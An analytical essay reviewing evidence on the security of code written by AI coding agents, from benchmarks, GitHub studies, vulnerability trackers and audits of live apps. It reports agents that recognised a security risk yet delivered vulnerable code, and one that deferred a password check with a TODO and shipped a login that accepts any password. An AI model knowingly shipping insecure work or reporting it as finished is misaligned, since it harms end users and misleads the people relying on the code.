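One objection is that nobody asked the agents for security. According to Farinha, a model may write insecure code because it can't write the defence or because it doesn't realise that the task requires one. When the specification doesn't mention security, a low score doesn't show which reason applies.

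Wu and colleagues tested the objection by rerunning four models with one sentence added to every task, asking for an implementation that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities" as well as functional. The last two columns below are the functional rate minus the functional-and-secure rate.

| Model | Functional and secure | With the reminder | Working but vulnerable | With the reminder |
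|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 65.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% |

The functional-and-secure rate rose by 15.6 to 21.5 points for three models and hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Functional rates rose or fell by at most 3.2 points. The objection is therefore partly right. Three of the models could write many of the defences but left them out because the task didn't mention them. Such a sentence is worth adding when using these agents, since it takes seconds to write and had little effect on whether the code worked.

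Even with the reminder, every model produced working, secure code on fewer than half of the tasks. The share of working but vulnerable solutions fell by about a third for GPT-5.6 Sol, a quarter for GLM-5.3 and a fifth for Qwen3.8-Max. For these three models, the share of working, secure solutions rose to about 50% for memory safety, file paths and deserialization. It remained among the lowest for information exposure and server-side request forgery, where a general request for security doesn't specify which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

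Wu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding, because a model may know how to hide a password but not realise that a particular one will end up in a public report. Telling the agent which weakness to avoid is a better test of whether it can write the defence.

SusVibes and BaxBench both include that test. The main SusVibes runs already included a general security reminder, so the objection doesn't apply to their low scores. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of weakness, Claude Sonnet 4's functional-and-secure rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead asked the agent to pick likely weaknesses before starting, its functional-and-secure rate was 14.5%, but its functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. On BaxBench, a prompt naming the tested weaknesses raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 56.1% to 68.6%. Opus 4.5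 is a newer model and BaxBench's tasks are different, so it's hard to say why naming the weaknesses helped more there.

More detailed instructions can also make an agent too strict for the functional tests. Farinha gave models security requirements that a selector had matched to each task. On 28 BaxBench tasks, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18. In one task, the new code required passwords of at least eight characters, while the functional test tried to register a user with "pass1", a mismatch that a reasonable reviewer would blame on the test. Farinha wrote the requirements and judged the causes of failure alone, so this result is more useful as a warning about the tests than as evidence for his method.

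### What the 25.1% leaves open

Every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark asks for code in which a person once made a security mistake. Most code isn't like that, so the best score doesn't mean that three-quarters of agent-written code is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. They ranked the public vulnerabilities by project size and by how many files and lines the fix changed, then took the highest-ranked ones in each language while covering every type of weakness. Estimating how often such mistakes reach released software requires other evidence.

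The score could also overstate security. A solution that resists the replayed attack counts as secure even if the agent has added a different vulnerability elsewhere. SecureVibeBench uses a scanner to try to catch these vulnerabilities, but half of the scanner's warnings are false, so it can't reliably measure how often they occur.

A comparison with human programmers is also missing. The original programmers would score zero, because the researchers selected code those programmers had got wrong. The same is true of SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, although Chen and colleagues present their design as a fair comparison with humans. Putting an agent in the same situation can show whether it repeats the original programmer's mistake. To learn whether agents are less careful than programmers in general, researchers would have to give other programmers the same specifications and run the same tests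 on their code.

Memorization can lower scores in these experiments as well as raise them, because a model may have memorized the vulnerable version of the code. The experts read 20 failed attempts per model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the flaw. Of the six models, Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies.

The Java tasks offer a rough check on whether memory of public code affects the results, because they come from company code rather than public CVE records. Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for 34% of the Java tasks and about 22% of the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 16% and about 27%, respectively. Fable 5's result would make sense if its memory of public code hurt its performance on the other tasks. But the Java tasks also differ in language and in the types of weakness they contain, so these results justify a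 proper experiment without establishing the cause.

Anthropic's safety filters stopped an unspecified number of Fable 5's attempts, and the benchmark counts these refusals as failures. That's reasonable for a user who needs the code, but a refusal isn't a vulnerability. The effect on the score can't be large, because Fable 5 failed the functional tests on only 40 tasks. If all 40 were refusals, and Fable 5 would have done as well on them as on the rest, its functional-and-secure rate without the filters would have been about 27.6%.

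Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the specifications and the tests. It came third, and Wu and colleagues see no sign that it had an advantage. Its rank doesn't rule one out, because the model might have ranked lower if another model had helped write the tests. The more important results, such as the gap between functional and secure code, appear for all six models and don't depend on Qwen's rank.

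The fairness of the hardest tests is a bigger concern. The controls show that the official fix passes, but not that a different secure solution would. In the syft task, according to the specification, the section containing the password appears in both kinds of output. The authors meant to leave open which of the section's fields to print, and an experienced programmer would know to hide a password. Still, an agent that prints the whole section is following the text quite closely. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six models produced a secure solution. Audits of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests concentrated among tasks that no agent solved, so an outside reviewer should start with those 252.

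### Are the security benchmarks filling up too?

CWEval, the source of the header example, has the smallest tasks of these benchmarks and is nearly saturated, which leaves little room to tell strong agents apart. It has 119 tasks, with reference solutions that average ten lines. Al Mamun and Uddin report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a functional-and-secure rate of 92.1% with their own method, which gives a model relevant CWE entries and tests its code. Claude Code with the same model and a security prompt scored about 87%.

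Scores on SusVibes are much lower but have risen quickly. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 at 6.1% in February 2026 and Cursor with GPT-5.5 at 24.0% in April. Endor Labs later measured 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, and Fable 5.1 reached 37.4% in September. The company changed its tasks and grading during the year, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The harness matters as much here as elsewhere. Fable 5 scored only 19.6% in Claude Code.

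Part of the rise comes from agents completing more tasks, but their working code has also become more secure. On these figures, 28% of GPT-5.5's working solutions in Cursor passed the security tests, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Haynes points out that GPT-6 Astra, from another company, has almost the same share, 41.5%, and takes this as a sign that the problem itself sets the limit. The two shares could easily be this close by chance, since Fable 5.1's (67 of 156 solutions) has a standard error of about 4 points.

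Wu and colleagues tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the 25.1% may already be out of date. The tasks are public on Harbor Hub, but a developer wouldn't need to train on them to get a much better score. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 24.7% to 46.2% with one extra sentence, which a company could add to its harness's standard instructions. That would help users who never think to ask for security, but if a leaderboard didn't report the harness's instructions, readers could easily think the model itself had become more capable.

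## Vulnerabilities in code that agents have shipped

Researchers have studied how often agents' mistakes reach real software by scanning agents' changes on GitHub, tracing published vulnerabilities to the changes that caused them, and auditing live applications. Benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities can't measure this. Scanners flag agents' code about as often as human code in established open-source projects. Auditors found vulnerabilities in nine out of ten applications that agents built almost entirely by themselves, but nobody has audited similar human-built applications for comparison.

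### Agents' changes on GitHub

The AIDev dataset collects pull requests from five coding agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 of these pull requests with 4,027 human ones from December 2024 to July 2025. Its security check covered 8,933 pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and searched the new lines for text patterns linked to eight types of weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

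Most of that difference comes from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the human ones. The human changes came from 810 projects where agents also worked, but fewer than a third of the agents' changes came from those projects. Kraishan's reported margin of error is consistent with a comparison that used all the agents' changes, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap.

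Kraishan's check flagged 1.6% of Cursor's changes and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for humans, so it had many more chances to match one of the check's patterns. All five agents' flag rates per line were close to the human rate.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found by contrast that, per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as humans and 1.51 times as many severe ones. They followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran the scanner Semgrep on the affected files before and after each change. The two studies used different rules and covered mostly different months, so they don't contradict each other outright. Together, they give little support to any claim that agents are much safer or much more dangerous than humans.

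Scanner warnings are also a poor count of vulnerabilities, as the manual check for SecureVibeBench showed. One of Kraishan's patterns at first mistook ordinary import lines for unsafe file access, which inflated that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, scanned 302,600 AI-written changes and gave an example of a command-injection risk that Copilot had added to a project called hysteria2:

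```
subprocess.run("systemctl stop ...", shell=True)
```

This passes a command to a shell, as the insecure `mount` services did. But here the command is a fixed string with no user input, so an attacker has no way to inject commands. The warning is still useful, because a later edit could put user input into the string. If agents use this style more often than people do, they will get more warnings without introducing more vulnerabilities. That could easily explain a 14% excess, but a 51% excess in severe warnings is harder to explain this way.

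All of these studies also depend on knowing who wrote the code. Xia and Miller, like Liu and colleagues, look for signatures, such as a line in the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Code that a developer pastes from a chat window has no signature, so they count it as human-written. Including this AI-written code in the human group tends to hide any real difference between the two groups.

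Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to avoid the problem by training a detector to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. They ran it on 1,000 popular projects and more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. They report that some types of weakness are more common in the code it labels as AI-written. But they tested the detector on human code from 2008 to 2010 and AI code from recent models. The detector could do well on that test by telling old code from new, in which case it would mislabel modern human code.

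Not all agent code gets the same scrutiny before it's merged. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents and found that maintainers took longer to review them and merged them less often than agents' other changes. Other changes may get no review at all. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more later rework, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. For every 10-point rise in the unreviewed share, this relative rework rate was about 6% higher. That is only an association, and it covers every kind of rework, but it suggests that the same agent may do more harm in a project that reviews fewer of its changes.

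### Published vulnerabilities

Counting published vulnerabilities avoids most false alarms, because somebody has already confirmed each one. For each vulnerability, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from the official fix, searches the project's history for the change that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that change for the signatures of about 40 AI tools. A language model is then used to check whether the change caused the flaw. From 46,831 security advisories between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical.

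One entry concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through chat programs. The owner lists the IDs of users who may give it commands. For the chat program Feishu, the code checked users' display names as well as their IDs against this list. Users can change their display names, so an attacker could set theirs to a permitted ID and get past the check. A functional test with one permitted user and one stranger would still have passed.

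The tracker linked 78 of 46,831 advisories (0.2%) to AI, but the true share is probably higher, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the tracker could trace and many AI tools leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register that the count is a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases, or one in 15 if AI wrote the faulty code in all 300.

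The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More agent-written code would produce such a rise even if the code were getting safer. A burst of interest in one project would also produce one, and five of the ten newest entries on the tracker's page in late March were for OpenClaw. To tell whether agents are writing safer code, the team would need to know how much agent-written code was in use each month and how hard people were looking for flaws in it.

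### Live applications and a missing password check

Many applications never get the scrutiny that leads to a security advisory. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for such applications on GitHub. They identified 9,041 projects in which Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable made the first change and at least 90% of all changes and lines showed signs of AI authorship. Of the web applications among them, 984 were live, and the researchers audited a random 200.

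Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, partly by sending harmless probes to the live site, and two of the researchers then reviewed the ones that remained. They confirmed 1,186, or 56% of the original 2,125.

The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%) and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. In 64% of the applications, users could reach data or functions they should not have had access to. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large volume of customer information this way. It also let an attacker run commands on its server and take full control.

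The most easily traced case is a sign-in page. An agent wrote the code before the application's database had anywhere to store passwords. In shortened form:

```
const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: check the password
// For now, just log them in.
req.login({ userId: user.id }, ...)
```

The first line looks up the account that belongs to the email address. The next step should compare the password with the stored one, but the agent left a note to add that check later and wrote code that logs the user in without it. Nobody added the check before the application went live, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could sign in as that customer with any password.

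This page would seem to its owner to work, because a customer who types the right password gets in. A functional test that used the right password would also pass, but testing a wrong password would have quickly exposed the hole. Deng and colleagues found 50 vulnerabilities like this one, in which an agent had put off a security step and never returned to it, and they rated 45 of them high or critical.

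A similar omission led to an official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757. Databases behind sites built with Lovable lacked adequate rules about which rows each visitor could read, so people who hadn't signed in could access other users' data.

The 91% figure has a sampling error of only about 4 points either way, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison. An equally thorough audit of small websites built by inexperienced people might also find a vulnerability in most of them. Deng and colleagues list industry figures beside their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the methods differ so much. Their sample also excludes private code and applications with more human involvement.

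RedAccess, which sells security products, told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Axios confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, RedAccess found the applications by searching Google and Bing for the services' web addresses, so the count leaves out sites that the search engines hadn't listed.

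Some of these services made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Replit replied that public applications are supposed to be accessible, and the owner of Base44 said that two of the applications reported as exposed were public on purpose. The services also complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the details they needed to investigate. The bank's data was still exposed, but the agent's code may have been fine, in which case testing it wouldn't have caught the problem.

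### Developers with and without an assistant

Field studies can't settle whether AI makes code less secure, because people choose which jobs to give an agent. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving all developers the same job and only some of them AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Each wrote the registration, login and link-saving functions of a small website, and the researchers checked the result for five kinds of flaw.

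Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 people for not following the rules on AI use, which may have made the groups less comparable.

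In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed two Java tasks: setting up an encrypted connection and getting a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Each developer used GitHub Copilot for only one of the tasks. Copilot helped them produce working code but didn't significantly improve its security. All the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

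Mousavi and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments that reached different conclusions. In one, 58 students working with an assistant made at most 10% more critical security errors. In another, 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an assistant and were more likely to overrate the code's security. In the third, 25 participants wrote more secure code with Copilot, but only on the harder task.

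Across all five experiments, assistants seem to have had no large, consistent effect on security. This finding may not apply to current agents, because the participants used older models that answered questions or suggested code, and they put the program together themselves. Someone who hands a whole feature to an agent may read much less of the code, but the agent may also write better code than those assistants did.

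### Whether security needs its own tests

The main reason to test security separately is that functional scores can rise without security improving. That happened to the developers with Copilot, and on the Last Secure Code Benchmark the model with the most working solutions had the fewest secure ones. Deng and colleagues' audit of live applications helps explain why. They attribute 55.5% of the vulnerabilities to security rules that the user hadn't stated, such as checking permissions on the server. An application without those checks often looks and behaves the same to an honest user, so functional tests don't reveal that they are missing.

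People who doubt the need for a separate requirement can accept all of this and still argue that stronger models, agents that review code, or automatic scanning will fix the problem later. On this view, it matters little whether an agent's first draft is secure, as long as the released program is.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Veracode, which sells code-security testing, has run the same kind of test on successive models. Because it profits from alarming results, the trend in its scores is more useful than their level. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that the average pass rate rose from 55% to 56% in a year. But that average covers more than 100 models, and weak ones can hide progress among the best. Claude and GPT-6 led the new results Veracode published in October, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently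 failing security checks*, described progress as coming slowly. The best agents' scores on SusVibes have risen much faster.

Deng and colleagues tested several remedies on the same cases. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran every set-up three times on each case, which makes 210 runs per set-up:

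| Set-up | Runs that repeated the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker model) | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (baseline) | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger model) | 26.2% |
| Terra, told to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, with a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, told the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, with a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. A few words about production more than halved the baseline rate, much as a one-sentence reminder had helped on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. In about a fifth of the runs that repeated a vulnerability, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway,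 often with a warning or a comment. In those runs, the agent needed a rule that the task wasn't finished until the risk was gone, such as a requirement to pass a security test before release, rather than more knowledge of security.

The weak result for self-review is little evidence against review agents in general. An independent agent told to attack the code might find far more, and the auditing agents in the same study found most of the vulnerabilities.

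Large projects already repair vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than they did a few years ago. Resilient Cyber's *newsletter 103* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed nearly 500 security bugs in one month, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, within a week of one another, launched competing services for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla has security engineers, but the owner of the sign-in page apparently had nobody in that role and would have needed to know that there was something to scan for. Repair also comes too late for customers whose records have already been copied.

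Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) provides the strongest evidence of what agents can do when security is the stated task. In a project with a partner called Theorem, Claude wrote computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For one library, which produces programs for RISC-V processors, the proof covers single-threaded test programs and rules out crashes from memory errors on every input up to a fixed size, whereas a security test tries only a handful of attacks. Work of this kind used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

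Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that such proofs suit language models well because a small, trusted checker rejects any wrong proof, however many mistakes the model makes along the way. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Both sides of the argument can cite this project. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the existing libraries before the proofs would work, which is the kind of later repair that the sceptics expect. But the project began with somebody stating a security property and requiring the code to satisfy it, which is a stricter form of what supporters of separate tests want.

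Some security properties are also harder to specify than others. "This program never reads memory it shouldn't" means much the same thing in every program, but "only this patient's doctor may open this record" depends on the application, and someone has to write it down before Claude can prove it. Faulty access control was the most common problem in the live applications, and most of their owners never specified who should see what. Proofs are therefore likely to help first with memory errors in widely used libraries, where agents already do comparatively well, and much later with access control in individual applications.

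### Measurements that would decide

A field trial could test the two views. A company would randomly assign new features to two release processes. Both would use the same agent, functional tests, review agent and scanner, but one would also require each feature to pass attack tests before release. Auditors would then try to break each feature without knowing which process it had gone through. If both groups had about the same number of vulnerabilities at release, the other checks would be enough without the attack tests. If the attack-tested group had clearly fewer, the requirement would be justified. The company should also record how long each vulnerability stayed open, because one that lasts an hour does less harm than one that lasts six months.

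If vulnerabilities were as rare as the patterns in Kraishan's study, such a trial would need about 2,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4.6% of changes to 2.9%. If a thorough audit found flaws in a quarter of the features and the attack tests halved that share, about 150 features in each group would be enough. A third group of features written without agents would provide the human comparison that the field studies lack.

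The share of working solutions that are also secure is the most useful measure for testing the claim about stronger models. Researchers would have to measure it on successive models with the same harness, new tasks and no mention of security in the prompt. If that share approached 100%, including for access control and exposed information, people could choose an agent by its functional score alone. On SusVibes, the share is still below 45% for the best agents.
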